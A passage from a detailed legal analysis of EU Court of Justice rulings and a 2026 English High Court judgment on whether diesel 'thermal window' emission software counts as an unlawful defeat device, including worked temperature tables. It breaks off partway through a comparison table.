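Volkswagen also disputed the temperature range the court had worked from, which was 15°C to 33°C, with EGR eventually falling to zero outside it. The company told AFP, in *EU court rules Volkswagen emissions software illegal* (2022), that EGR in the affected cars was fully active down to 10°C "and thus for most of the year". It expected the ruling to have a "minor" effect and predicted that owners' claims based on thermal windows would keep failing.

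Volkswagen had some room to defend its temperature-dependent controls. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells noted that the court had not banned all thermal windows and had not defined "most of the year". National courts still had to decide whether each window qualified for the exception. The KBA had approved the new software and had not withdrawn the cars' type approvals.

The 10°C figure is of limited help to Volkswagen because it is slightly above the UK's average outdoor temperature, so a British car could spend around half the year in colder air. The size of the reduction may be a better argument. According to one account of the software, updated cars kept 85% of their EGR down to −9°C. If so, the reduction was much smaller than the court had assumed.

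### Severe cold and mild cold

The manufacturers' case is strongest in severe cold. When the incoming air is very cold, recirculating too much exhaust adds further cooling that can stop the fuel from burning reliably, and the engine may misfire or stall. This can happen to a new car with a clean valve, so maintenance would not prevent it. Stalling in fast traffic is an immediate danger, which even Sharpston's strict reading might cover. The owners' own expert on the Mercedes cars, Smithers, tended to accept that engines need less exhaust recirculation at some point to keep combustion going.

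At 10°C to 15°C the manufacturers have to rely much more on gradual fouling. A car that runs full EGR on a 12°C morning will probably reach its destination without trouble. To justify turning EGR down, its maker would have to show that deposits form noticeably faster at 12°C than in the test laboratory, and that they would jam the valve despite normal servicing. It would also have to show that the valve would fail dangerously before the driver noticed a warning light or rough running and took the car to a garage. Cockerill, who was more receptive to the manufacturers than the Court of Justice had been, still thought their case "sometimes teetered close to suggesting that any risk would justify" a defeat device.

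The Euro 5 Mercedes E220 CDI originally reduced EGR when the outside air was below 15°C and the exhaust was bypassing the EGR cooler. After a software update, it did so only below 0°C. Mercedes may have changed other settings at the same time, or accepted more wear. But if the updated car can run safely at 12°C without that reduction, it is hard to argue that the original needed it to avoid an immediate hazard.

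## How the Court of Justice narrowed the exception from 2020 to 2022

In December 2020, in a case about test-recognition software, the Court of Justice ruled that preventing gradual engine fouling does not justify a defeat device. In July 2022 it applied the same reasoning to thermal windows. It also ruled that the exception does not cover devices that operate for most of the year, a limit that is not in the regulation's text.

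These were all preliminary rulings. When a national court is unsure what an EU law means, it can ask the Court of Justice, which interprets the law and leaves the national court to establish the facts and decide the case. The Court of Justice therefore never decided whether a particular engine needed its thermal window.

### *CLCV*: clogging and ageing are not damage

The 2020 ruling arose from a criminal investigation in Paris. On 28 September 2015, ten days after the EPA's accusation, a vice-president of the Île-de-France regional council reported a carmaker to the Paris prosecutor. The company appears only as "X" in the judgment, which the Danish law report *MRF 2020.22* (2020) reprints in full, but Canadian Manufacturing's *Volkswagen loses top EU court case in diesel scandal* identified it as Volkswagen. More than 1,200 people joined the proceedings as civil parties. Lawyers call the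 case *CLCV*, after a French consumer association that took part.

In tests by UTAC, the French approval laboratory, some of the company's cars emitted 2 to 3.6 times as much NOx as they had at type approval. A second institute examined three cars and found that the EGR valve opened much wider when the software detected the approval test. An expert working for the investigating judges estimated that the cars would have produced up to 50% less NOx if EGR had worked on the road as it did in the test, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-693/18* (2020). They would also have clogged faster, needed more frequent and more expensive maintenance, and performed less well.

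The company's broadest defence was that EGR is not an emission control system. It argued that such a system treats exhaust gas after it has formed, whereas EGR stops some of the NOx from forming. If the Court had agreed, a thermal window that acted only on EGR could not have been a defeat device. The Court rejected the argument because EGR's only purpose is to limit NOx, and because the approval test measures emissions at the tailpipe, regardless of how the car reduced them.

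The judges in Paris also asked whether slowing an engine's ageing or clogging could justify a defeat device. The regulation does not define "damage" or "accident", so the Court adopted Advocate General Sharpston's ordinary meanings, under which both generally involve something sudden. It agreed with her that clogging and ageing count as neither, because they are foreseeable and part of a car's normal operation.

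The Court gave two more reasons. The first is the principle that courts read exceptions strictly, to keep them from negating the general rule. Beck noted that the Court had applied this principle before, in a 2004 case about driving licences and a 2018 case about genome-edited organisms. The second is the purpose of the regulation, which is to limit NOx throughout a car's normal life. If manufacturers could fit defeat devices simply to keep engines clean, the ban would have no effect. This is the Court's best reason, because every manufacturer could use that excuse for every diesel.

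The exception still covers protection against "sudden and exceptional damage", but the Court limited this to immediate risks of damage that create a specific hazard when someone is driving the car. The risk must exist when the device acts, rather than build up over months of driving, and the hazard must be a danger on the road rather than a repair bill. The risk of an engine misfiring on a motorway at −20°C might meet both requirements, but soot slowly filling an EGR cooler meets neither until something else goes wrong.

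Sharpston had examined the facts in more detail than the Court of Justice did. She pointed out that, according to the expert, the EGR system "does not damage the engine", and concluded that the device did not appear to be necessary. In May 2021 the Court repeated its ruling on ageing and clogging in an order in another case.

*CLCV* left manufacturers with thermal windows one obvious reply. The software in the Paris case recognised the approval test, and theirs did not.

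### The software that replaced Volkswagen's test-recognition device

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reply in *GSMB Invest* (2022). In January 2011 an Austrian company, GSMB Invest, bought a Volkswagen Caddy Maxi van with an EA189 engine from the dealer Auto Krainer. In May 2017 Volkswagen updated the engine software to remove the test-recognition device. GSMB Invest sued that December to cancel the sale, arguing that the update had replaced the old defeat device with a new one. A regional court in Klagenfurt referred the case to the Court of Justice.

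Two more Austrian courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about the same software, in *IR v Volkswagen AG* (2022) and *DS v Porsche Inter Auto GmbH & Co KG and Volkswagen AG* (2022). The Court decided all three Austrian cases on 14 July 2022 as a Grand Chamber of 13 judges, whereas three judges had decided *CLCV*.

According to the Klagenfurt court, the updated van had full EGR only at outside temperatures between 15°C and 33°C and altitudes below 1,000 metres. Outside those limits, the EGR rate fell linearly to zero, and NOx rose above the legal limit. The KBA had authorised the update after concluding that it contained no prohibited defeat device. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it made no difference that Volkswagen had installed the thermal window after selling the cars, according to its press release on the three rulings, *Judgments of the Court in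 Cases C-128/20, C-134/20 and C-145/20* (2022).

Auto Krainer said the Klagenfurt court had misunderstood the software, because the 15°C threshold applied to the air entering the engine, which is on average 5°C warmer than the air outside. By its account, the van kept full EGR down to an outside temperature of 10°C, and the rate then declined gradually to zero at −5°C. Establishing facts is the national court's job, so the Court of Justice answered the questions on the facts the Klagenfurt court had given it, without deciding who was right. The rulings therefore apply to a window of 15°C to 33°C, whether or not Volkswagen's software had one.

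### Normal use means ordinary European driving

Before considering the exception, the Court had to decide whether the thermal window was a defeat device. Auto Krainer argued that "normal use" meant NEDC test conditions, which would have put the software outside the definition.

The Court held that normal use means the real driving conditions usually found in the European Union. It relied on manufacturers' general duties in Articles 4(2) and 5(1), which cover road use. The Court had already held in *CLCV* that a device that ensures compliance only during the approval test is incompatible with those duties. *GSMB Invest* extended this to a device that ensures compliance only within a temperature range that covers the test but not normal driving.

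The Court put thermal windows in the same legal category as test-recognition devices. It did not find, and did not need to find, that Volkswagen had designed the window to pass the test. It was enough that the emission controls worked fully under test conditions and were reduced in ordinary weather.

Nobody in the case disputed that temperatures below 15°C and roads above 1,000 metres are normal in the EU. The Court also relied on a cold-start rule, which requires manufacturers to show the approval authority that a diesel's NOx after-treatment gets hot enough to work efficiently within 400 seconds of a start at −7°C. It inferred from this rule that cars must meet the emission limits at temperatures well below 15°C. Cockerill later rejected that view, holding that the limits apply only in the approval test.

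### The conditions for using the exception

Having found that the window was a defeat device, the Court turned to the engine-protection exception. Its answer contains four tests, and a device has to pass all of them:

1. Without the device, there would be an immediate risk of damage or accident to the engine.
2. That risk is serious enough to create a specific hazard when the car is driven.
3. At the time of type approval, no other technical solution could have avoided the risk.
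4. In normal driving conditions, the device does not operate during most of the year.

The Court began its analysis of immediate risk by asking what counts as the engine. Volkswagen's thermal window protected the EGR valve, the EGR cooler and the particulate filter. An annex to the 2008 regulation implementing the emission rules lists the engine separately from pollution controls, and it classes EGR and particulate filters as pollution controls. Advocate General Athanasios Rantos had drawn the same distinction in his September 2021 opinion. Protecting these parts is therefore not enough by itself to qualify for the exception.

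Auto Krainer and the German government replied that slow fouling of these parts can end in a sudden loss of power, and that nobody can predict when a valve will fail, even with regular maintenance.

The Court left this argument partly open. Its test allows for an immediate risk to the engine "caused by a malfunction" of an EGR component, and the Court left the Klagenfurt court to decide whether the evidence showed one. This is hard to reconcile with the ruling on clogging, since clogging is the usual reason a valve jams. The two could be reconciled by looking at the risk when the device acts. The risk is immediate if running full EGR at 12°C would endanger a well-maintained car on that journey, but a product of ageing if it would only bring forward a failure 50,000 km later. The Court does not draw this line explicitly, and manufacturers have more room to argue here than anywhere else in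 the four tests.

The Court largely conceded the German government's point that "damage" has a wider meaning in English and German than in French. It kept its interpretation anyway, relying on the purpose of the regulation and the principle that exceptions are read strictly. The result therefore no longer depended on the dictionary definition that had attracted so much criticism in 2020.

The exception requires a driving hazard because Article 5(2)(a) refers to protecting the engine "and" to the safe operation of the vehicle. A manufacturer therefore has to show both, as Rantos had also concluded. A device that prevents sudden engine damage but does not make the vehicle safer to drive does not qualify.

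The third test settles much of the argument over "need". Auto Krainer and the German government argued that a manufacturer did not have to use the best available technology, that thermal windows were the state of the art when the authorities approved these cars, and that a court should weigh environmental interests against manufacturers' economic ones.

The Court answered with the regulation's seventh recital, which Beck had cited in the manufacturers' favour. The Court held that the recital shows legislators had already taken costs into account when they set the emission limits, so courts could not count them again when applying the exception. The regulation does not prescribe any technology, so manufacturers are left to find one that works. The Court added that high research costs, expensive equipment or more frequent servicing cannot by themselves justify a defeat device.

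A manufacturer therefore can't create a need by choosing cheaper parts, even if few competitors were using better ones. But the test is based on the technology that existed at type approval, which helps makers of older cars.

The relevant date is less clear for cars that received a software update. The Court referred to the approval "of that device or the vehicle equipped with it", which for Volkswagen's replacement software could mean either the car's original approval or the software's approval several years later. Emissions technology had improved in between, but Volkswagen could not add an SCR catalyst to a finished car by changing its software.

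### Why a genuine need is not enough

The fourth test applies even to a manufacturer that has passed the other three. The Court acknowledged that Article 5(2)(a) "does not formally impose any further conditions". It derived the test from the relationship between a rule and its exception, and cited neither *CLCV* nor Rantos for this part of its reasoning.

The regulation bans defeat devices except in very specific circumstances. If a device that operates for most of the year in normal driving qualified for the exception, the exception would apply more often than the ban. The Court considered this result a disproportionate breach of the principle that cars must limit their NOx emissions.

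Suppose a manufacturer proves that its engine will cut out without warning below 14°C unless the software reduces EGR, and that nobody could have built the engine differently at the time. It has then shown an immediate risk, a driving hazard and the lack of an alternative. But much of Europe is below 14°C for most of the year, so if the exception applied, the car could legally run with weakened controls on most journeys. A sturdier engine that needed protection only below −10°C would get the exception for a few days each winter. The exception would therefore allow more pollution from engines that coped worse with their own emission controls.

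The fourth test removes that advantage. Under this test, an engine that cannot safely run its emission controls in ordinary weather is unsuitable for approval, and its weakness does not justify an exemption. This is harsh on the imagined manufacturer, which has no lawful software setting left because the car is dangerous with full EGR and illegal with reduced EGR. The manufacturer has to change the hardware or stop selling the car.

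Some invented cases show how the tests divide the work:

| What the device does | Likely result under the Court's tests |
|---|---|
| Reduces EGR below 15°C to slow the build-up of soot | Fails: no immediate risk |
| Reduces EGR below −10°C to stop a part cracking after the car has parked | Fails: no hazard while driving |
| Reduces EGR below −10°C to prevent stalling, although a better valve would have prevented it | Fails: another technical solution existed |
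| Reduces EGR below 14°C because the engine would otherwise cut out, with no alternative | Fails: operates for most of the year |
| Reduces EGR below −15°C because the engine would otherwise stall, with no alternative | Could pass |

The fourth test is also much easier to apply than the others, because a court can judge whether a device operates for most of the year from the temperature threshold and a weather record. It needs expert witnesses and durability data, most of which belongs to the manufacturer, to judge whether an engine faces an immediate risk.

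### *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* and the question of cost

Four months later the same software came before the Court of Justice of the European Union again in *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* (2022), a case from Germany. In October 2015 the KBA had ordered Volkswagen to remove its test-recognition device. In June 2016 it authorised the replacement software for cars including the Golf Plus, as it considered the defeat devices still in them lawful. The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe appealed to the KBA that November, received no decision, and went to court in 2018.

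The administrative court in Schleswig-Holstein agreed with the group that the window was a defeat device. It noted that Germany's average temperature in 2018 had been 10.4°C, so the software was already reducing EGR in average weather. But it asked whether a court should judge "need" only by what was technically feasible at type approval, or also consider manufacturers' costs and competitiveness.

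On 8 November 2022 the Court of Justice repeated its July ruling that a device is needed only if no other technical solution could have avoided the immediate risk when the authority approved the device or the car. It did not adopt a softer standard that would let a manufacturer defend whatever the industry was generally doing, although the reference to technical feasibility might have suggested one. The Court also ruled that environmental associations must be able to challenge such approvals in court.

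The Court repeated the most-of-the-year test in its reasoning but not in its formal answer to the German court. It also stated the point in the heading of the accompanying press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-873/19* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022).

The two sets of judgments describe the software differently. The Klagenfurt court had said EGR fell to zero in a straight line, while the Schleswig-Holstein court found that it fell no lower than 85% until the temperature dropped below −9°C. The Court of Justice nevertheless called the two windows identical. The difference may not have affected the legal principle, but it matters a good deal to how the fourth test works in practice.

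### A year in Vienna

Vienna's long-run monthly average temperatures range from about 1°C in January to 22°C in July. The table compares them with the 15°C to 33°C window and gives the EGR rate implied by each of the two more detailed descriptions of the software. Auto Krainer's version gives full EGR at 10°C and none at −5°C, so at 1°C the rate is (1 + 5) ÷ 15, or 40%. The figures for the Schleswig-Holstein version are based on the assumption that the rate rises steadily between 11°C and 15°C.

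| Month | Average temperature | Within 15–33°C? | EGR rate, Auto Krainer's version | EGR rate, Schleswig-Holstein version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1°C | No | 40% | 85% |
| February | 3°C | No | 53% | 85% |
| March | 7°C | No | 80% | 85% |
| April | 12°C | No | 100% | 89% |
| May | 16°C | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| June | 20°C | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| July | 22°C | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| August | 21°C | Yes | 100% | 100% |
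| September | 16°C | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| October | 11°C | No | 100% | 85% |
| November | 6°C | No | 73% | 85% |
| December | 2°C | No | 47% | 85% |

In Vienna, seven months, totalling 212 days, average below 15°C. That is 58% of the year, so a car with the window the Court assumed would fail the fourth test there. The shortfall comes entirely from cold, since no month averages close to 33°C and only the hottest summer afternoons would exceed it.

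If Auto Krainer was right about the threshold, the window would operate for less than half the year, because only five months average below 10°C and their 151 days make up 41% of the year. It could then pass the fourth test, but it would still have to pass the other three. A dispute over where the sensor sits, which shifts the threshold by five degrees, could therefore decide whether the device is illegal regardless of what the engine needs.

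The last two columns show that, averaged over the 12 months, Auto Krainer's version leaves the car with about 83% of its full EGR rate and the Schleswig-Holstein version with about 92%. Only Auto Krainer's version passes, even though it gives up more EGR over the year and so probably emits more NOx. The fourth test measures only how long a device operates, not how much it reduces EGR. A manufacturer could satisfy the test by reducing EGR more steeply over fewer months, though it would then have to show that the engine needed such a steep reduction.

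Monthly averages are only a rough guide to the temperatures people drive in. May and September average barely above 15°C, so many of their days, and most of their early mornings, are colder than that. But people drive more by day than at night, and an April afternoon in Vienna is often warmer than 15°C. A commuter who leaves at six in the morning would drive outside the window for much more of the year than someone who drives only after lunch.

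The Court referred to driving conditions prevailing in the territory of the EU, which suggests that a judge in Vienna should not consider only local conditions. Manufacturers generally sell a car with the same approved calibration from Finland to Portugal, so a standard that varied by city would be unworkable. But the Court did not say whether to weight the average by population, distance driven or number of cars. The choice could be decisive for a threshold of 10°C, but it probably makes little difference for one of 15°C, since most large cities north of the Alps are colder than that for more than half the year.

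### The campaigners' argument

In its case against the KBA, Deutsche Umwelthilfe argued that the thermal window became active at average German temperatures, and that manufacturers could design engines that did not need to weaken their emission controls in such weather. These points support the objection that an exception in force for most of the year has replaced the rule, because the ban on defeat devices then applies only in summer.

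Environmental and consumer groups had been making a related complaint since before the 2022 rulings. After *CLCV*, an umbrella group of clean-transport organisations said that national authorities could no longer let carmakers "prioritize profits over our health", Canadian Manufacturing reported. It wanted manufacturers to repair the cars and compensate buyers across Europe. In these groups' view, carmakers used the engine-protection argument mostly to hide a decision to save money, and the public breathed more NOx as a result.

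The objection about the rule and its exception is stronger than the one about profits because it does not depend on the manufacturer's motives. A manufacturer may sincerely believe that its engine needs protection at 12°C, but a ban that does not apply on an ordinary day in March is still ineffective.

A defender of the manufacturers can answer that how often an exception applies is weak evidence of whether it is justified. Legislators wrote three exceptions to the ban and put no time limit on this one. If cold air really endangers engines, it does so just as much in countries where it is common. This is a fair reading of the text, and the Court came close to admitting that.

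The campaigners' second point answers this argument better. Manufacturers can't control the weather, but how well an engine tolerates it depends largely on design. In the French tests, the Mazda 6 came very close to the Euro 6 limit in cool weather with EGR alone. This suggests that any need for protection in mild weather came partly from design choices, and that the law did not have to accommodate it as unavoidable. However, one car does not prove that every manufacturer could have done the same, especially under Euro 5.

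### Rulings since 2023

Since then, the Court's best-known thermal-window rulings have dealt more with the consequences of an unlawful device than with the conditions for a lawful one. In March 2023, in a case brought by the owner of a Mercedes with a thermal window, it ruled that buyers can claim compensation, Euronews (2023) reported.

On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025), which concerned two Volkswagen diesels with a thermal window threshold of 10°C. One car had the window from the start, and the other received it in an update, according to the Court's press release (2025). (In the press release, the software reduces EGR above 10°C, which must be a slip for below.) Claims Journal (2025) reported the Court's holding that a carmaker remains liable for an unlawful device even if the car met EU approval standards, because approval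 does not guarantee that the device is legal. That weakens an argument Auto Krainer made in 2022, which relied on the KBA's view that the window was permissible.

The Court decided *CLCV* on 17 December 2020, two weeks before the Brexit transition period ended, so its strict reading of "damage" still bound Cockerill in the English High Court. The 2022 judgments on normal use and the most-of-the-year test were not binding because they came after the period ended. In July 2026 the carmakers largely won the first stage of the English litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026).

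## Why the English High Court read the ban more narrowly in 2026

On 10 July 2026 Cockerill ruled that a thermal window is not a defeat device merely because it weakens a car's emission controls in ordinary weather. In her reading, a defeat device must sense the official test, or conditions at the test's boundary, and its purpose, judged objectively, must be to make the controls work better in the test than on the road. Most of the thermal windows in the case therefore fell outside the ban, and the manufacturers didn't need the engine-protection exception for them.

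The case combined about 1.6 million claims against 16 manufacturers. The judges managing it chose Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan to go first. Engineers restored earlier software on sample vehicles and tested them in the laboratory and on the road. Twenty vehicles featured in the trial, including a Mercedes E220, a Ford Fiesta and a Nissan Qashqai, and the experts' reports ran to more than 10,000 pages. The rulings on the law also bind the other manufacturers in the case.

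The owners alleged about 40 devices but said that only about seven of them detected the emissions test. Cockerill limited the ban to devices that detect the test, so most of the other allegations failed, regardless of how the software affected NOx emissions.

### The argument from the wording

Cockerill admitted that a quick reading of Article 3(10) favours the owners. A reader who skims the long middle of the definition sees a ban on any design element that makes the controls less effective in normal use. She thought this ignored the words about sensing and purpose, and she reasoned as follows:

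1. The device must sense something and make the emission controls behave differently in real life.
2. The definition does not specify what "differently" is measured against, and the only possible answer is the test.
3. So the device must sense whether the car is being tested, and change the controls as a result.

The conclusion does not follow, because a thermal window makes a car behave differently on a cold road than in a warm laboratory by sensing only temperature, the first item listed in the legal definition of a defeat device.

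She also relied on the phrase "for the purpose of activating, modulating, delaying or deactivating" a control. If the aim did not matter, she said, the drafters could have written "activates". But the stated purpose is to adjust a control, and a thermal window has that purpose too. Other language versions gave her reading a little support. The Danish, Dutch and Romanian terms translate as "manipulation device", which suggests cheating, but the German term means a device that switches something off.

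In her better textual argument, she compares the ban with its exceptions. Courts read exceptions narrowly, and a manufacturer has to prove that one applies. These rules are reasonable if the ban covers only cheating, but harsh if it covers every small reduction in EGR.

However, on Cockerill's reading the engine-protection exception would very rarely apply. It is hard to see how an engine could need a device whose purpose is to do better in a test. She acknowledged this and answered that the exception may be very narrow but is "still conceptually there". Her example of an engine that might need such a device involved the later road test, which these cars did not have to take.

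### Purpose, history and practicality

The owners argued that the regulation's only real purpose was cleaner air. Cockerill agreed that this was its main purpose, but she also gave weight to the manufacturers' points about keeping diesels affordable and tightening the rules gradually, and to the regulation's aim of giving manufacturers certainty. She thought it would be surprising if the early rules required more of a car than the later, supposedly stricter ones.

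She added that a narrow ban matters less once the official test resembles real driving. That is true for cars approved under the road test that began in 2017, but for the cars in dispute, a narrow ban leaves most cold-weather driving without any specific rule.

The history only partly supports her reading. In the early 1990s, six American truck manufacturers were caught using software that recognised the test, and she inferred that the drafters had this kind of cheating in mind. She also pointed to the EU's 2024 regulation for the Euro 7 standard, which bans "manipulation devices". But the new definition covers a vehicle that appears to comply when tested but doesn't on the road, and it does not require the device to sense the test. A recital she quoted also calls for a "broad assessment", in line with the Court of Justice's case law on defeat devices, which by 2024 included the thermal-window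 rulings.

Cockerill gave a lot of weight to practicality. On the owners' reading, showing that a device "reduces the effectiveness" of the controls requires a comparison. The EGR rate changes constantly, even during the test, so there is no single test setting to compare with. The NEDC contains no hills, so it has no equivalent for a car climbing one at 90 km/h. The parties proposed at least five methods of comparison, and she found problems with all of them. She thought manufacturers needed a clearer line because they can face criminal penalties for fitting a defeat device.

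This is a serious objection to the owners' broadest claim, that even a tiny reduction in EGR is unlawful without an exception. It is less convincing for temperature, because a laboratory can run the same NEDC trace in the cold, as the joint test programme did. In one Euro 5 Nissan Qashqai, the software kept part of the EGR system off until the coolant had warmed up, which took about ten minutes in a cold NEDC. Cockerill accepted the result, 4.75 times the emissions limit, as proof of reduced effectiveness. She also found no proper justification for the setting, but it is lawful under her definition because nobody alleged that the software detected the test.

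The judge saw only two real options, the manufacturers' reading and some version of the owners'. A ban on substantial reductions would have been a compromise between them, but the regulation gives no figure for "substantial".

### The owners' replies and the boundary device

According to Cockerill, the owners considered the test-recognition argument "little short of outrageous". They replied that Article 3(10) is about normal use, of which the test is only a small part, and that a device that turns down NOx control on the road is a defeat device, whatever level of control it starts from. They also argued that the Court of Justice's 2020 ruling in *CLCV*, which bound her, required a broad reading because a narrow one would undermine the regulation's aims. She answered that *CLCV* concerned software that plainly recognised the test and decided nothing about other kinds.

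A reply from the owners changed Cockerill's mind about part of the manufacturers' case. Mercedes had argued for a definition limited to devices that recognise the test itself. The owners asked how anyone could enforce the ban against a device that did not match the test exactly but still worked against the purpose of the rules. Cockerill called this a strong point and rejected Mercedes' definition because it would invite manufacturers to detect "the foothills of the test" instead.

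She therefore included what she called boundary devices. Their two hallmarks are settings close to the test conditions and no good reason for starting there. Suppose a car runs full EGR only between 19°C and 31°C, and its maker can't explain those figures. The test room is between 20°C and 30°C, so the software would very likely be a boundary device. A thermal window that starts at 5°C would not be one.

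A threshold of 15°C is harder to classify because it is fairly close to the test range. Whether it is banned would probably depend on the maker's reasons. Cockerill said that using the test boundary as a rough starting point for calibration might be legitimate. An engineer who tuned the car at 20°C and gave little thought to colder weather might therefore not breach the ban, even though the car's emissions on a cold road could be much the same as if the engineer had meant to cheat.

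The "good reason" test also lets manufacturers justify some devices more easily than the exception does. To use the exception, a manufacturer has to prove that the device is needed to prevent sudden damage or a real danger. The "good reason" test is part of the definition of a defeat device, so the burden of proof is on the owners, and a good reason need not involve danger.

Another control in the Nissan cars shows how much this reading can permit. It cut EGR when the driver demanded more torque, and its limits matched the NEDC plus a margin. In road tests of the Euro 5 Qashqai, EGR was off for 50% of the time in the software's cold mode and 19% in its hot mode. An expert said NOx would "increase drastically" during the cuts. Cockerill held that the control was not a test-recognition device because the margin was significant.

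She also accepted that a manufacturer may tune a car to improve its test result if it already knows that the car would pass on its ordinary settings. Ford compared such tuning to a job applicant giving the best possible answer. If the manufacturer discovers only years later, during a lawsuit, that the ordinary settings would have passed, the tuning may look more like cheating.

### The two unlawful devices

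Cockerill found two devices unlawful. One, in the Euro 5 Mercedes E220, kept the engine cool. A thermostat normally lets coolant into the radiator at 95°C. This device lowered the target to 70°C, but only under certain conditions, including outside air between 15°C and 35°C and moderate engine speed. It also had a timer that ran for 1,300 to 1,600 seconds if the engine was started at 20–30°C, longer than the 1,180-second test.

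The owners said that other software reduced EGR as the engine warmed up, so a cooler engine kept more EGR and produced less NOx. The device could also operate on the road, for instance after a gentle cold start in mild weather. But Mercedes' expert had no credible explanation for the device, and the KBA had made findings against it. The judge classed it as a boundary device.

The other device was in some Euro 5 Peugeot-Citroën vehicles. It split the main fuel injection in two under conditions that matched the most demanding part of the NEDC's motorway section. Mr Justice Constable, who is handling the next stage of the litigation, said in an August 2026 summary of the evidence that the split mode had operated for one second in all the road tests. Cockerill accepted that the device's main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but she still found it unlawful because of how it worked in practice.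 A device that hardly ever operates outside the test can therefore be unlawful even if it has a legitimate benefit.

### Why she did not follow the 2022 ruling

*GSMB Invest*, the 2022 ruling on Volkswagen's thermal window, did not bind Cockerill, but she could take it into account. The owners argued that she needed weighty reasons to depart from it. She did not accept this as a general rule, but she agreed that she needed some reasons here, because the same wording is still in force in the EU and British approvals can rest on EU documents.

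Her most important reason concerned the Court of Justice's use of the −7°C cold-start rule. The court said the rule "confirms" that cars must meet the emission limits well below 15°C. She said this was wrong because diesels do not have to take the −7°C emissions test, which does not measure NOx anyway. Diesel manufacturers only have to give the approval authority information, including how quickly the NOx after-treatment warms up. Petrol cars must take the cold test, but they are allowed to emit 15 to 18 times as much in it as in the warm test.

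She was right that the limits did not apply outside the test, as both sides in London agreed. But she overstated the error when she wrote that the Austrian court had told the Court of Justice that diesels must pass the cold test. The passage she quoted mentions only the requirement that after-treatment be hot enough within 400 seconds. That requirement exists, but the Court of Justice drew the wrong conclusion from it. The word "confirms" also suggests that the rule was extra support. The Court of Justice also relied on manufacturers' duty to limit emissions effectively in normal use, which does not depend on the cold-start rule.

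Her next reason was that nobody in the Austrian case had disputed that temperatures below 15°C and altitudes above 1,000 metres were normal, whereas in London the parties argued about both at length. The 2022 judgment does describe these points as common ground, so her criticism is accurate. But she went on to find that normal use extends down to 3°C, which means a window that closes at 15°C still weakens the controls across 12 degrees of normal temperatures. The concession may therefore have misled the Court of Justice about altitude, but not about temperatures between 3°C and 15°C.

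Cockerill also said that the Court of Justice had much less evidence than she did. It considered one manufacturer's engine, at an early stage of the cases, and seems to have assumed that a steady fall in EGR was enough to make the software a defeat device. Her criticism has some force, since that court treated two quite different descriptions of Volkswagen's software as identical. Evidence from many engines can also show whether a reading is workable, but it can do little to settle what "senses temperature" means. Cockerill herself said that the difference in evidence might not have been enough on its own.

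These reasons weaken the 2022 ruling, but they don't show that a device must detect the test to count as a defeat device. The judge recognised this, writing that the case against thermal windows might still be right but had to succeed on the arguments made to her.

The two courts might have agreed about Volkswagen. Cockerill observed that nearly all the earlier European cases involved devices that met her definition. Volkswagen's window of 15°C to 33°C, limited to low altitudes, is close to the test conditions and could be a boundary device. The disagreement matters most for wider windows, and where the carmaker can give a plausible reason for the threshold.

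### A strict exception, with some differences

Cockerill held that manufacturers must prove that a device falling under the ban is justified. She followed *CLCV* in counting only damage that poses an immediate hazard on the road, which excluded clogging and wear.

She was more lenient than the Court of Justice on four other points:

| Question | Court of Justice, 2022 | Cockerill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
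| Are EGR parts and filters part of the engine? | No | Yes |
| Must the device protect both the engine and safe driving? | Yes | No, either is enough |
| Does an alternative technical solution rule the exception out? | Yes, and cost is no excuse | Not always, and cost can count but almost never decides |
| Can the device operate for most of the year? | No | Yes |

The judge based her reading of "engine" on the approval paperwork, which lists EGR and particulate filters under the internal combustion engine. She also noted that legislators had added "safe operation" separately, after the engine-protection wording. If both conditions had to be met, she reasoned, a manufacturer could not use a device that prevented a serious danger to people unless it also protected the engine. She still required engine damage to create a hazard on the road, so treating the conditions as alternatives mainly helps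 manufacturers with dangers that leave the engine unharmed. She thought escaping ammonia might qualify if it was frequent or severe enough, but she had too little evidence to decide.

She was harshest about the most-of-the-year test, which she said the Court of Justice had "conjured from next to nothing". She asked why a device that really is necessary for safety should be allowed only against rare risks. This is her best-founded departure from the 2022 ruling, since the regulation contains no such limit, as the Court of Justice had admitted. If an engine would cut out below 14°C without its thermal window, and nobody could have built it differently, the window could be lawful under her reading but would still fail the Court of Justice's test.

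The judge did not think the law required a manufacturer to use a "diamond-encrusted" alternative that worked perfectly but would price a budget car out of its market. Owners who argue that a better technology was available have to prove that it was.

Despite these differences, the exception would have made few devices lawful. Cockerill said that even on a wider reading of the ban, the manufacturers' justifications would mostly fail on the evidence she had heard. Her table of results names only one exception as making a device lawful, the one for conditions already included in the test. So the two courts differ mainly over what the ban covers.

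### Normal use: 3°C to 30°C

Cockerill thought someone would almost certainly try to appeal, so she also decided what would follow if her definition were wrong. She found that normal use covers temperatures from 3°C to 30°C, altitudes up to about 600 metres, and up to 95% of a vehicle's range of torque and engine speed.

The owners had argued for a range of −15°C to 40°C, which in effect treated all conditions that weren't abnormal as normal. She wanted conditions that were common and regularly encountered. For altitude, she considered how much of the EU's population a limit would exclude. A limit of 600 metres excludes 6.8% on one expert's figures and 10.3% on another's. She thought more than 10% was too many to exclude, but she preferred the first expert's data, which was more detailed. For temperature, she mentioned data suggesting that 97% of driving in the EU takes place between 0°C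 and 30°C.

The 3°C limit is far below the temperature of the test room, so an 8°C November morning counts as normal use. In Vienna, only December and January have average temperatures below 3°C. If a higher court adopted the wider reading and kept this range, manufacturers could still weaken the controls in freezing weather without needing an exception, but not on most days of the year.

### What the wider reading would have caught

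Cockerill considered two alternatives. One was a compromise she called the "template" approach, under which a setting used in the test should also be used at an equivalent point on the road, within her range of normal use. The other was the owners' full case, which defined normal use more broadly. Under both, a device still had to reduce the effectiveness of the controls.

Two official accounts of the results appear to conflict. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a press summary, states that an alternative approach would establish defeat devices in every lead manufacturer's cars. Constable counted the devices that the owners would have proved and listed none for Ford. The table at the end of Cockerill's detailed findings contains one for Ford:

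| Manufacturer | Devices in the table | Unlawful on Cockerill's reading | Proved on the owners' full case, by the table | Proved, by Constable's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
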